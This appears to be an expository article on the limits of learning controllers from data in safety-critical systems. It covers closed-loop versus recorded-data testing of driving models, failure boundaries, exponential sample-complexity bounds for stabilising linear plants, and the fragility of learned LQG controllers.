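# Limits of Learning from Growing Data in Safety-Critical Control

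## Learned controllers and what counts as failure

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and adjusts the throttle. Engineers used to write such rules by hand, starting from equations of motion, and still do for many machines. Increasingly, though, they fit the rule to data, such as logs of human driving, demonstrations in which a person guides a robot arm, or millions of attempts in a simulator. More data usually makes a learned controller better, but it is hard to predict how much it will improve and where it will still fail once it stops improving. People need to know both before the controller takes over a car or an aircraft.

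### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system they want to control the *plant*. When a car turns left at a junction, the plant is the car. Its *state* consists of the quantities, such as position, heading and speed, that together with the commands determine what it does next. The commands are steering, throttle and brake. Many times a second, the controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, receives measurements and issues a command. The car moves, and the next measurements reflect the move. In symbols, x(next) = f(x, u, w) and u = π(x), where x is the state, u the command, π the controller and w anything that disturbs the plant, such as a gust of wind.

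Caltech's online summary of a control textbook defines feedback as the connection of two or more systems so that each influences the other, and calls the arrangement a closed loop when the connections form a cycle. Because of this cycle, a controller's errors affect its later inputs, unlike errors in labelling a series of photographs. A slightly wrong steering command, for example, changes what the car's cameras record afterwards.

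The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies the term "safety-critical" to systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. A system counts as safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below what society tolerates in that setting. The tolerated level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect about 25,000 years to pass before a fatal accident. Any argument that a machine is safe enough depends on its operating conditions, meaning the weather, loads, roads or surfaces for which its designers intended it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers cases in which every part works as intended but the situation exceeds what the system can handle, such as when a learned controller steers off the road at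 an unfamiliar junction.

### Three ways to learn a controller

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), describes many methods, most of which take one of three approaches.

An engineer can fit a model of the plant and design the controller from that model. In the simplest version, the engineer records states x and commands u, assumes that x(next) = Ax + Bu, and uses least squares to find the A and B that best match the record. Standard design methods then produce a controller for the fitted model, with some margin for the error in the fit. This approach is attractive because the engineer can often bound this error and use the bound to derive a guarantee about the closed loop, but the guarantee depends on how well the assumed form of the model matches the plant.

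Behaviour cloning copies an expert and requires no model. A learning program receives pairs of states and expert commands and fits a function that predicts the command from the state. The expert may be a human driver, or optimisation software that makes good decisions too slowly for live use, which a neural network can imitate at speed. The pairs come only from states the expert visited, so data from good drivers includes few examples near the edge of the road.

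Reinforcement learning also does without the expert. The controller tries out commands, a formula assigns each result a numerical reward, and the learning program adjusts the controller to increase the expected total reward. For example, to teach a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, Schoellig and colleagues gave the most reward when the pole stood upright and nearly still with the cart near the middle of its track. These methods need little prior knowledge of the plant but a great many trials, so developers often run them in simulation. In their standard form, they have no safety guarantee.

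### Recorded-data tests and closed-loop tests

Whichever route developers take, they can test the controller in two ways. In a recorded-data test, the controller receives a moment from a log of human driving and outputs a plan. A program then scores the plan, for instance by its distance from the path the human took, but the car never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the controller's output moves the car, on a road or in a simulator, and the controller has to continue from wherever its earlier outputs have put the car.

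Driving researchers call the recorded-data test "open-loop evaluation", a term that can confuse control engineers. They use "open loop" for a system that runs without feedback, like a heater on a timer that stays on for an hour however warm the room gets. A driving model in a recorded-data test does respond to measurements, but its commands don't affect the measurements it receives next.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns in three closed-loop simulators built from real driving logs. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that grades a four-second plan made from a single logged frame, and their plans succeeded on 86 to 95% of its turns. In the closed-loop simulators, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, even under a more lenient rule, and the best result for any model in any one simulator was 68%. Replays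 of the human drives passed 88 to 100%. The car hit no other vehicle in nine of ten failed turns, so traffic was seldom the problem.

Gao and colleagues point out that NAVSIM tests only states the human driver reached, so the model's errors never carry over into the next frame. In closed loop the errors do carry over, and they produce *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a controller meets in operation and those in its training data. External changes can also cause shift, such as snowfall or moving a robot to another workbench. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds two more reasons for the gap between the tests. Recorded traffic does not react to the car, and a score based on the human's path can penalise a good manoeuvre because the human chose a different one.

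Tests on recorded data are easy to run and repeat, and they can help predict closed-loop performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results and found no significant relation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score across seven methods. But NAVSIM's score, which replaces that distance with checks for collisions, road edges and progress, ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though eight is a small sample.

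Ranking controllers is easier than certifying one. *ContinualDrive* (2026) studies what happens when developers update a driving planner with new data. Recorded-data error ranked twelve updated planners fairly well. Yet two release rules that approved an update if its recorded-data error had fallen each approved six of the twelve, for a total of seven distinct planners. All seven scored lower in closed loop than the planner they would have replaced, three of them by a statistically detectable margin. In one run, the average error over eight seconds shrank by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.45. A recorded-data score may well identify the better of two controllers without showing whether either can perform a basic manoeuvre such as a left turn.

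### Three meanings of "failure boundary"

A failure boundary is the border between the states or conditions a controller handles and those in which it fails. Drawing one requires a definition of failure, such as leaving the road or dropping the part, and a time limit for the task. Even when both are specified, people use "failure boundary" to mean three different things.

One border separates the plant's starting states that end well from those that end in failure, with the plant, surroundings and controller held fixed. Gao and colleagues tested this by rotating the car on the spot at the entrance to turns that a model otherwise passed. Rotating it four degrees, towards a side that depended on the model, caused failure in a fifth to a third of those turns. Shifting it five centimetres sideways caused failure in one of 176 runs. For many of those turns, the border therefore lay within a few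 degrees of the car's original heading.

Another border lies in the operating conditions, where the starting states stay ordinary but the road surface, load or light changes. A controller may recover from large deviations on dry asphalt but from hardly any on ice. The border in state therefore moves as conditions change, and at some point there may be no safe starting states left.

The last is a limit on what further data can improve. Schoellig and colleagues give a small example of a controller that moves a system to a goal position and makes its predictions directly from recorded runs. On flat ground, the theory requires at least 51 recorded time steps. With far fewer, the controller cannot compute a command. With 51 or more, it behaves like one with an exact model of the plant, and more data doesn't improve it. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needs more than 51 steps, and some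 error still remains.

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some permitted sequence of commands can still avoid failure. A car travelling at 100 km/h, ten metres from a wall that spans the road, is outside this set because no command can prevent the collision, even though it has not happened yet. The set depends on the plant and the limits of the commands, and is the same however good the controller is.

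In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) define the *recoverability* of a particular controller, ρ(s, k), as the probability that the controller succeeds within k more steps from state s. The failure boundary is the set of states where this probability equals a chosen threshold. A run crosses the boundary at the first step where recoverability over the remaining time falls below the threshold. They estimated recoverability for a simulated robot arm by resetting it to the same state 16 to 32 times and counting the successes.

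### A plant with limited commands

A plant whose state is a single number x shows how these ideas fit together. Let x(next) = 2x + u, where the command u must lie between −1 and 1 and the task is to bring x to zero. With u = 0, x doubles at every step, much as a stick balanced on its end tips faster the further it leans.

Suppose x is positive (the negative side is a mirror image). The strongest correction available is −1, which gives 2x − 1. From 0.9, the plant then goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a milder command brings it to zero. From exactly 1, full correction only holds the plant at 1. From 1.1, it goes to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and keeps growing. The plant can therefore return to zero if and only if it starts with |x| below 1. This holds however u is chosen, so no amount of data can move the border. Control theorists call such commands saturated, and *On Controllable Abundance Of Saturated-input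 Linear Discrete Systems* (2017) cites work on them from as early as 1961.

Now let a learned controller copy an expert who uses u = −2x, which returns the plant to zero in one step. The expert is careful, and the demonstrations never leave the range from −0.3 to 0.3, so no command in the log exceeds 0.6 in size. Suppose the learned rule matches the expert perfectly within that range and levels off at 0.6 outside it. On the recorded data its error is zero. In closed loop it succeeds from 0.5, by way of 0.4 and 0.2. From 0.7 the plant goes to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, and by the second step not even a perfect controller could bring it back. The learned controller's border is at 0.6, well inside the plant's border at 1. (The interval between −0.6 and 0.6 is its *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which it brings the plant back to its target.)

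In this example, the position of that border depends on where the data lie. A million more demonstrations between −0.3 and 0.3 would not move it. Demonstrations reaching 0.4 would move it to 0.8, and demonstrations reaching 0.5 would move it to 1, where it would stay permanently.

Both borders also depend on the operating conditions. If a heavier load raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, the plant's own border shrinks to about 0.67 and the learned controller's to 0.4. At a multiplier of 3, the learned controller no longer brings the plant back from any starting point, although a controller designed for that load could still do so from anywhere within 0.5.

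When there are random disturbances, the failure boundary depends on the chance of recovery required. If the earlier example with a multiplier of 2 also receives a random push of +0.1 or −0.1, equally likely, at every step, the learned controller's chance of eventually bringing the plant back close to zero falls linearly from 100% at x = 0.5 to 0% at x = 0.7. The boundary is still at 0.6 if the required chance is 50%, but moves to 0.51 if it is 95%. Finding the boundary takes a few lines of algebra in this example, but for a car with cameras it means searching through a vast number of simulated situations.

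### Five ways to extend a technique

Researchers who say that a learning technique "scales" may mean that it keeps improving with more data, works in new conditions, remains effective over longer runs, can control harder plants, or can serve a larger fleet. Success in one of these respects does not imply success in another.

More data may not help in new conditions. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks, first with 50 human demonstrations per task and then with 100. Successes rose from 61 to 71 out of 90 under the same lighting and background as the demonstrations, but only from 47 to 49 with a different tablecloth, dimmer light from one side and shuffled objects. The National Academies describe a sharper case from drone racing. A controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human champions won easily after a small change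 to the track. Switching simulators can have the same effect. Five of the seven models that Gao and colleagues compared, their own included, had a "home" simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. Those five passed 64% of the turns on their home simulators and 36% on the other two.

A controller is more likely to fail at some point on a longer run. If it passes each turn with probability 0.95 and the turns are independent, it gets through ten in a row only about 60% of the time. In one simulator with long routes, the six released models never reached 16 to 40% of the turns, mostly because an earlier mistake had ended the drive.

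Plants that are harder to control leave less room for error. In the worked example, the recoverable set extends to a deviation of 1/(a − 1), where a is the factor by which the plant multiplies deviations at each step. If a is 11, the plant becomes unrecoverable at a deviation of 0.1. Harder plants can also raise the *sample complexity*, the least data a method needs to reach a stated performance with a stated confidence.

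Rare failures occur more often across a larger fleet, even though each car is no more likely to fail. If a controller fails once in ten million kilometres, a car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than six centuries, on average, to have a failure. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about fifteen a year.

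## How much data it takes to stabilise an unknown system

A learned controller must first stabilise its plant, which means bringing small deviations back towards zero. Some plants need very little data for this, while others need enormous amounts. Bruce Lee, a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in *Understanding the Limits of Machine Learning*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that learned controllers can beat human pilots in drone races, yet many learning methods fail on simple benchmark plants. Nikolai Matni, Lee's adviser, said that people usually blame failures on poor measurements, but that learning can fail for lack of data even when the learner measures everything.

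Lee and Matni work mostly with linear plants, the simplest models of a robot, which follow x(next) = Ax + Bu + w, where w is a random disturbance. Any wider class that includes linear plants has a worst case at least as bad, although a particular nonlinear plant may be easy to stabilise.

### Counting samples

A sample records one time step: the state, the command and the state that followed. The sample complexity of stabilisation is the smallest number of samples N from which a learning method produces a stabilising controller with probability at least 1 − δ for every plant in a stated class. The method must work for every plant because, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) points out, a program designed for a single plant could ignore the data, always output that plant's controller and need no samples.

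In favourable cases, few time steps are needed. A simple drone model has 12 state variables and 4 commands, so A and B together contain 192 unknown numbers. Each time step supplies 12 equations, so 16 steps would be enough if there were no disturbances. With disturbances, the error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of time steps, so halving it takes four times the data. The signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much the state moves relative to the disturbances, also matters and is tiny in some plants. The survey by Tsiamis and colleagues shows that the amount of data needed rises as this ratio falls.

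These tend to be *underactuated* plants, which have fewer commands than state variables, so some variables move only because others move them. A drone's motors, for example, cannot push it sideways directly. They change how fast it rotates, which changes its tilt, then its sideways speed, and then its position. The *controllability index* κ is the number of time steps that commands need to reach every part of the state. Formally, it is the smallest k for which the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(k−1)B] has rank n, where n is the number of state variables. It equals 1 if every variable has its own command, and n if a single command enters at the end of a chain of n variables. For small movements around a hover, a drone's index is 4.

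### One weak link

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, begin with a plant that has two state variables. Apart from disturbances, it follows

x₁(next) = x₁ + αx₂

x₂(next) = u

Without control, x₁ stays wherever the disturbances have carried it. The command can move x₁ only by setting x₂, which shifts x₁ by αx₂ one step later. To bring x₁ back towards zero, the command must have the opposite sign to x₁ if α is positive and the same sign if α is negative. A controller that doesn't know the sign of α is like someone steering a boat for the first time who doesn't know that pushing the tiller left turns the boat right.

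The rule u = −5x₁ shrinks deviations by about 30% per step if α = 0.1, but makes them grow by about 37% per step if α = −0.1. The learner therefore has to find the sign of α, which takes longer the closer α is to zero. If disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 act on x₁ and the learner tries commands of size 1, each command has an effect of size α, hidden in noise of size 1. Getting the sign right 95% of the time then takes about 2.7/α² steps, which is 270 steps for α = 0.1 and 27,000 for α = 0.01.

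Since α can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite number of samples is enough for all such plants. Tsiamis and colleagues therefore restrict the class to plants in which every link, including the one from the command, has at least some strength μ. The sample complexity is then finite but can still be enormous.

### Longer chains

Tsiamis and colleagues compare two plants, each a chain of n variables running from xₙ, where the command enters, to x₁. Every link before the last adds μ times one variable to the next, where μ is below 1. The chains differ only in the last link, which adds μx₂ to x₁ in one chain and subtracts it in the other. Disturbances act only on x₁.

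A command reaches x₂ after n − 1 steps, and each step multiplies it by μ, so it arrives at μ^(n−1) times its original size. With μ = 0.5 and ten variables, that is 1/512. One chain then adds half of this reduced command to x₁, and the other subtracts half, while disturbances of size 1 also change x₁ at every step.

The proof that this makes learning hard has three steps. First, no linear rule u = Kx stabilises both chains, because the weight on x₁ has to be negative for one and positive for the other. A learner that succeeds on both must therefore be able to tell them apart. Second, doing so with a failure probability of at most δ requires a minimum amount of evidence, log(1/(3δ)). The unit of evidence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the true plant than under the other one. Third, each time step contributes only 2μ²x₂²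 of evidence on average, and x₂² shrinks like μ^(2n−2). Putting these together gives their Theorem 1:

Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ))

Here N is the number of samples and σ² is the cap on the average squared command, so the left side is the number of samples times the input energy. The index κ equals n for these chains, and δ must be below ½. The factor with 1 − μ appears because the proof allows for variables that keep part of their old value, which lets earlier commands add up. Variables in the chains described above keep none of their old value, and for these chains a direct calculation raises the bound by a factor of 1/(1−μ)², or four when μ = 0.5.

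The table gives the theorem's minimum for μ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and σ² = 1.

| Controllability index κ | Samples needed, at least | Recording time at 100 samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 2.4 seconds |
| 10 | 249,000 | 41 minutes |
| 15 | 255 million | 29 days |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 83 years |

Each additional link multiplies the number of samples required by 1/μ², which is four here. Demanding more reliability by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 only roughly doubles it. The bound holds for any method of computing a linear rule from the data and for any exploratory commands within the energy cap, so a better algorithm can't lower it. At the drone's index of 4, the same formula gives only 61 samples. Drones' short chain may therefore be part of the answer to Lee's puzzle, although the low figure doesn't prove that they are easy to learn.

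### The most that a chain can demand

Tsiamis and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the data needed. Their method fits a least-squares model to the plant's response to random commands, then designs a controller that allows for error in the model. For plants whose links have strength at least μ and whose matrices have size at most M, the method succeeds once Nσ² exceeds a polynomial in (M/μ)^κ, M^κ, n and log(1/δ). The sample complexity is therefore at most exponential in κ.

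The amount of data needed then depends on how fast κ grows with the size of the plant. If κ grows only like the logarithm of n, the exponential turns into a polynomial. With μ = 0.5 and κ = log₂ n, the factor (1/μ)^(2κ) is n². A plant with a thousand state variables can be manageable if it has enough well-placed actuators, while a single chain of twenty state variables is not. The upper bound has a larger exponent than the lower bound, and Tsiamis and colleagues do not know whether M matters or appears only because of their proof method.

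They built on an earlier result about *system identification*, the task of estimating the plant's matrices. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, showed that the data needed to estimate A grow only polynomially with n when commands or disturbances push every state variable directly, but can grow exponentially when they don't. In their simulation of a chain where each variable became half of itself plus half of its neighbour, the number of samples that least squares needed appeared to rise exponentially with the chain's length. This did not settle how much data control requires, because a controller can often work without an accurate model of the whole plant. In the later proof, the learner needs to know only the sign of one link in the plant, but learning that sign can still take an exponential amount of data.

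In the 2022 paper, Tsiamis and colleagues also study controllers that learn while they operate. Such a controller's *regret* is its total extra cost over T steps compared with the best controller for the true plant. Regret grows in proportion to √T, and they prove that for some plants the factor in front of √T is at least 2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n). The difficulty here is that the plant responds too strongly to commands, rather than too weakly. In a chain of integrators, where each variable adds up the values of the one before it, small exploratory commands build up into large deviations, so every experiment adds substantially to the regret.

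### Disturbances in every state variable

The stabilisation bound assumes that disturbances do not act directly on most of the chain. If a disturbance of size 1 also acted on x₂, x₂ would move even without a command, and the learner could determine the sign of the last link in about ten steps, however long the chain. This is a serious restriction, because real machines vibrate and flex in many places. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether plants can still be exponentially hard when disturbances act on every state variable.

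Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that they could. Their plant is again a chain, with links of strength v, but x₁ is now multiplied by r > 1 at each step, so it grows without bound if left alone. In one version, the command acts only at the far end of the chain. In the other, it also pushes x₁ directly, by a tiny amount m per unit of command.

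That tiny push matters because the chain weakens commands so much. A controller has to send very large commands for anything useful to reach x₁ through the links. The direct push acts on the same large commands and can ruin the correction. Zeng and colleagues prove that if m is at least (2v/(r−1))^n, no rule u = Kx stabilises both versions. They set m at twice this value and found that telling the versions apart takes at least

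N ≥ (σ_w²/(2σ²)) ((r−1)/(2v))^(2n) log(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_w² is the variance of the disturbances and v is less than (r−1)/2. With r = 2, v = 0.25 and ten state variables, m is about 0.002. If commands and disturbances have the same size and δ is 0.05, the learner needs about a million samples.

In a simulation, Zeng and colleagues gave the learner every number in the model except the direct push, which it estimated by least squares. Although this is about as easy as identification gets, the run length needed for 90% of 200 trials to produce a stabilising controller grew exponentially with n. The links had strengths of 1.01 to 1.09, whereas the proof by Tsiamis and colleagues works only for links below 1. Strong links evidently don't prevent exponential growth if the plant is unstable enough. But the simulation doesn't show whether they prevent it in the plants Tsiamis and colleagues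 were asking about, whose deviations don't multiply at each step.

Zeng and colleagues considered only controllers that compute the command from the current state. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026), by three members of the same group, studies controllers that also use earlier states. This memory can let one controller stabilise plants that differ much more. For example, two plants might each have one state variable and respond equally to commands, but multiply deviations by different factors. A controller without memory can stabilise both if the factors differ by less than 2, while one that also uses the previous state can do so if they differ by less than 4.

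With enough memory, one linear controller can stabilise both versions of the 2023 plant, whatever the size of m, but no linear controller, with any amount of memory, can stabilise two chains that differ in the sign of a link. The sign-flip proof applies only when disturbances miss part of the chain, and the 2023 proof applies only to controllers without memory, so neither covers a controller with memory on a plant where disturbances affect every state variable. Some numerical evidence suggests that the difficulty persists. In computations with two to five state variables, the largest m that controllers using the three latest states could tolerate shrank exponentially as the chain grew. How memory changes the number of samples needed is still unknown.

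### Learning only the unstable part

Collecting a long record from an unstable plant is difficult because the state can grow quickly in the meantime. If x₁ doubles at every step, it grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) points out that earlier methods needed a number of steps proportional to n to learn a full model, by which time the state could be exponentially large in n. A linear plant's motion splits into *modes*, patterns that each grow or shrink at their own rate. The paper proposes concentrating on the unstable modes, since the stable ones die out without control.

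Learning only the unstable part of a system can save a lot of data. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) gives a data requirement that grows roughly like ℓ² times the number of commands, plus n, where ℓ is the number of unstable modes and n is the number of state variables. Learning on the whole state requires n² times the number of commands. For a plant with 100 state variables, two unstable modes and one command, the figures are 104 and 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) extends the approach to plants with random disturbances. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, extend it to plants with hidden state variables, provided that the stable part is weak enough for the controller to treat it as a modelling error.

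These results are consistent with the exponential lower bounds, even though the 2023 chain has exactly one unstable mode. Such estimates leave out constants that depend on the plant, including how strongly commands reach the unstable modes. In the chain, that strength shrinks exponentially with n. Concentrating on unstable modes reduces how much must be learned, but it doesn't make a weak effect of the commands on those modes easier to detect.

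### Worst cases and particular plants

The lower bounds above all concern the hardest plants in a class, but a developer has only one plant. A machine with an index of 20 may be easy to learn if its links are strong or vibration shakes every part of it. Some researchers therefore derive *instance-specific* bounds, which consider only plants in a small neighbourhood of the true one. Including these nearby plants prevents a learner from succeeding by a lucky guess, and keeping the neighbourhood small excludes extreme cases irrelevant to the developer's machine.

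*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) shows that a worst case can be uninformative. It studies excess cost, or how much worse a learned controller performs than the best one. Over all stable plants with a single state variable, the worst excess cost is infinite because some of these plants barely respond to commands, so this result is no reason to worry about a plant that responds well.

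Whether prior knowledge of the physics helps depends on the same distinction. With μ = 0.5, the two sign-flipped chains differ by 1 in a single entry of A, and even a rough physical model would rule one of them out. Car designers, for example, know which way a car turns when the steering wheel turns left. The two plants in the 2023 example differ by only 0.002 when r = 2, v = 0.25 and n = 10, so a model accurate to 0.01 cannot separate them. It would help to know how the machine is built, for example that its motor has no direct connection to the first part of the chain.

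Carefully designed inputs reduce the number of samples needed for some plants but not for others. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, assume that the engineer has already narrowed the plant down to a finite list of candidates. In their simplest example there are two candidates, which differ only in whether one link has strength 0.1 or 0.2. Every unit of input energy yields the same amount of evidence, so designed inputs are no better than random ones. If the plant also has d unrelated state variables, each with its own input, random inputs waste most of their energy on those variables and can need up to d + 1 times as many samples as a design that concentrates on the uncertain link. Shortening the list of candidates does not help if the two that remain are hard to tell apart.

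### Changing the experiment or the machine

The most direct way to strengthen a faint signal is to use larger commands. Theorem 1 sets a minimum for samples times energy, so commands ten times larger reduce the minimum number of samples a hundredfold. On long chains, the commands needed soon become impractically large. For the chain with κ = 20 to need no more samples than the one with κ = 10, its commands would have to be about a thousand times larger. The theorem caps only average energy, but real motors have a maximum output, and large experimental commands can push a plant out of its recoverable set.

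Lee advised asking whether one has the right system before asking whether one has the right algorithm, and perhaps adding a sensor or an actuator. In the chains above, adding an actuator helps far more than improving the algorithm. In a chain of 20 variables, a second actuator placed halfway along lowers κ to 10, which reduces the theorem's minimum from 260 billion samples to 249,000. A sensor would not help there, because the learner already sees the whole state. Sensors matter when some of the state is hidden. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) studies that setting and also treats the design of the machine as a step towards learning from less data.

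Matni gave another reason to look at the machine first, which is that even the best controller may perform badly on plants like these. Moving x₁ by one unit in the 20-variable chain takes a command of about a million units, even for an engineer with a perfect model. Few people would build such a machine on purpose, so the most extreme figures in the table probably describe few real products. Milder versions are easier to build by accident, for instance by driving a load through several flexible joints. If performance is still poor after a team has collected a great deal of data, Matni takes that as a sign that the system is a hard one and something about it has to change.

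## Systems in which small estimation errors cost a lot

A controller that stabilises its plant can still perform much worse than the best one. For example, a drone that sways around its hover point for minutes is stable but too unsteady for filming. The amount of data needed for good performance depends on how hard the plant is to estimate and how much each estimation error degrades performance. On one plant described below, an error of about 0.001% in a single number is enough to make the closed loop unstable.

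### The price of a wrong parameter

Control theorists usually study this question with the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The plant is linear, the controller measures the whole state x, and the cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where u is the command. The matrix Q penalizes deviations, and R penalizes large commands. With one state variable and one command, the cost is the average of qx² + ru². For a known plant, a standard equation gives the best controller, which has the form u = Kx.

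Few machines can measure their whole state. In the partially observed version, called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* control or LQG, the controller receives only y = Cx + v, where v is random sensor noise. The best controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from past measurements and commands, and a gain to turn that estimate into the next command. Both the filter and the gain depend on the model of the plant, so an error in the model can degrade both.

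Suppose that one parameter is unknown and the controller is optimal for an estimate that is wrong by e. For small e, its cost on the true plant is about ½He² higher than that of the best controller, where H, the *cost Hessian*, measures how sensitive the design is to a wrong parameter. After N recorded runs, a good estimate has an error variance of about 1/(N·FI), where FI, the *Fisher information*, measures how much one run reveals about the parameter. The expected excess cost is therefore about ½H/(N·FI).

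The plant x(next) = ax + u + w is easy to learn when a is unknown, the disturbance w has variance 1 and the cost is the average of x². The best command is −ax, which leaves only the disturbance and gives a cost of 1. If the controller's estimate of a is wrong by e, the cost rises to 1/(1 − e²), or roughly 1 + e², so H is 2. A run of 25 steps in which x² averages 4 has a Fisher information of 100. Ten such runs reduce the expected excess cost to 0.001, which is 0.1% of the best cost.

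When several parameters are unknown, H and FI become matrices, and Tr(H·FI⁻¹) takes the place of H/FI. It adds up the same ratio over separate directions of error, so a direction contributes most if the design is sensitive to it and the data reveal little about it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* proves that, once N is large enough, the worst-case excess cost in a small neighbourhood of a given plant is at least

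¼ Tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N

for any algorithm that turns recorded runs into a stabilising linear controller. The restriction to linear controllers matters little, because the best LQG controller is linear. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common remedy for hidden state in reinforcement learning, does not get round the bound.

*Certainty-equivalent design*, a very simple method, comes close to this limit. It fits a model and then designs the controller as if the estimate were exactly true. As N grows, its excess cost approaches ½ Tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N, provided the resulting controllers stabilise the plant. With plenty of data, a better algorithm could therefore at most halve the number of runs needed. Experiments that concentrate on the parameters to which the design is most sensitive can save more runs.

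Lee and colleagues proved a similar lower bound for fully measured plants in 2023. For many plants, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of state variables times the number of commands, but they also found a chain for which it quadruples with every added variable. Each link in this chain doubles the command, so a slight misjudgement of the command's strength grows into a large error at the far end. The chains in the previous section weakened commands instead. The newer bound reduces to the 2023 one when the sensors measure the whole state without noise, but hiding part of the state can make H far larger.

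### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed by example that LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile. They have no guaranteed *gain margin*, the range of factors by which the plant's response to commands can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. LQR controllers do have guaranteed margins for plants that run in continuous time.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a version of the example with time steps of a tenth of a second. The best LQG controller kept the plant stable only while the plant's response to commands stayed between 98.02% and 100.07% of the assumed strength, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than expected would have made the system unstable.

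They then used reinforcement learning to search for a controller, starting from 30,000 random points and taking 100 improvement steps from each. To save time, they computed the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from trials. The best controller they found had a control cost only 8% above the optimum, but it tolerated an increase of just 1.1% in the plant's response. The reward did not penalise fragility. They point out that a controller trained on one robot could fail on another of the same type because of ordinary manufacturing differences.

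Fragility concerns what happens when a plant differs from its model. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* connects it to the amount of data, using a variant of Doyle's plant:

x₁(next) = 2x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂(next) = 2x₂ + θu + w

The same disturbance w acts on both variables. The unknown parameter θ is the actuator's strength, and its true value is 1. A sensor measures x₁ with noise of variance σ, and the cost is the average of (x₁ + x₂)² + σu². A small σ therefore means an accurate sensor and a small penalty on the command u, which ought to make the plant easier to control.

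When σ is close to zero, the best controller drives the sum x₁ + x₂ towards zero at every step. Once x₂ equals −x₁, the next x₁ is 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, so the deviation persists, and the controller does little to remove it because the objective penalizes only the sum. For a small positive σ, the deviation shrinks by a fraction of about √σ per step, or 1% if σ is 0.0001. Errors in the Kalman filter's estimate fade equally slowly. A wrong θ couples the deviation to the estimation errors, because a poor estimate leads to a poor command, whose unexpected effect makes the next estimate worse.

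As a result, H is about 2048/σ^1.5. If the controller could measure the whole state, there would be no estimation errors and H would be about 9/√σ. At σ = 0.0001, H is about two billion with only x₁ measured and 900 with the whole state measured. The closed loop also tolerates less actuator error when only x₁ is measured. It becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.001% stronger than the design assumes, compared with about 1% when the whole state is measured.

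The Fisher information in runs recorded with a fixed stabilising controller approaches a constant as σ falls, so the excess cost scales as 1/(Nσ^1.5). Cutting σ a hundredfold then requires a thousand times as many runs to keep the excess cost the same. This difficulty can't be seen from the cost of the best controller when θ is known exactly, which approaches 29 as σ falls.

The paper describes this plant as contrived, with no obvious physical counterpart. A variant that is stable without control has an H that grows at the same rate, so instability does not explain the difficulty. Similar sensitivity occurs in real plants that respond strongly to some combinations of commands and weakly to others, such as high-purity distillation columns.

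### A plant that first moves the wrong way

When a pilot raises an aircraft's nose to climb, the downward push on the tail makes the aircraft sink slightly before it rises. Control theorists call plants with this kind of response *non-minimum-phase*. The same 2026 paper analyses a small one:

x₁(next) = x₁ + x₂ + w₁

x₂(next) = θx₁ + x₂ + u + w₂

y = x₂ − ξx₁ + v

Here θ is unknown, with a true value of 0, and ξ is a known positive number. Without noise, a single command of size 1 raises x₂ to 1 permanently, and x₁ then grows by 1 at every step. The reading y jumps to 1, then falls by ξ per step and eventually becomes very negative. It is positive for ten steps before changing sign if ξ = 0.1, and for a hundred if ξ = 0.01.

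As ξ approaches zero, the controller has to infer x₁ from an ever weaker signal in the measurement. H grows at least as fast as ξ⁻⁷, while the Fisher information in data recorded with the best controller grows no faster than ξ⁻³. At these rates, the excess cost scales as ξ⁻⁴/N. Halving ξ multiplies H by about 128 and the information by about 8, so it takes about sixteen times as much data to reach the same excess cost.

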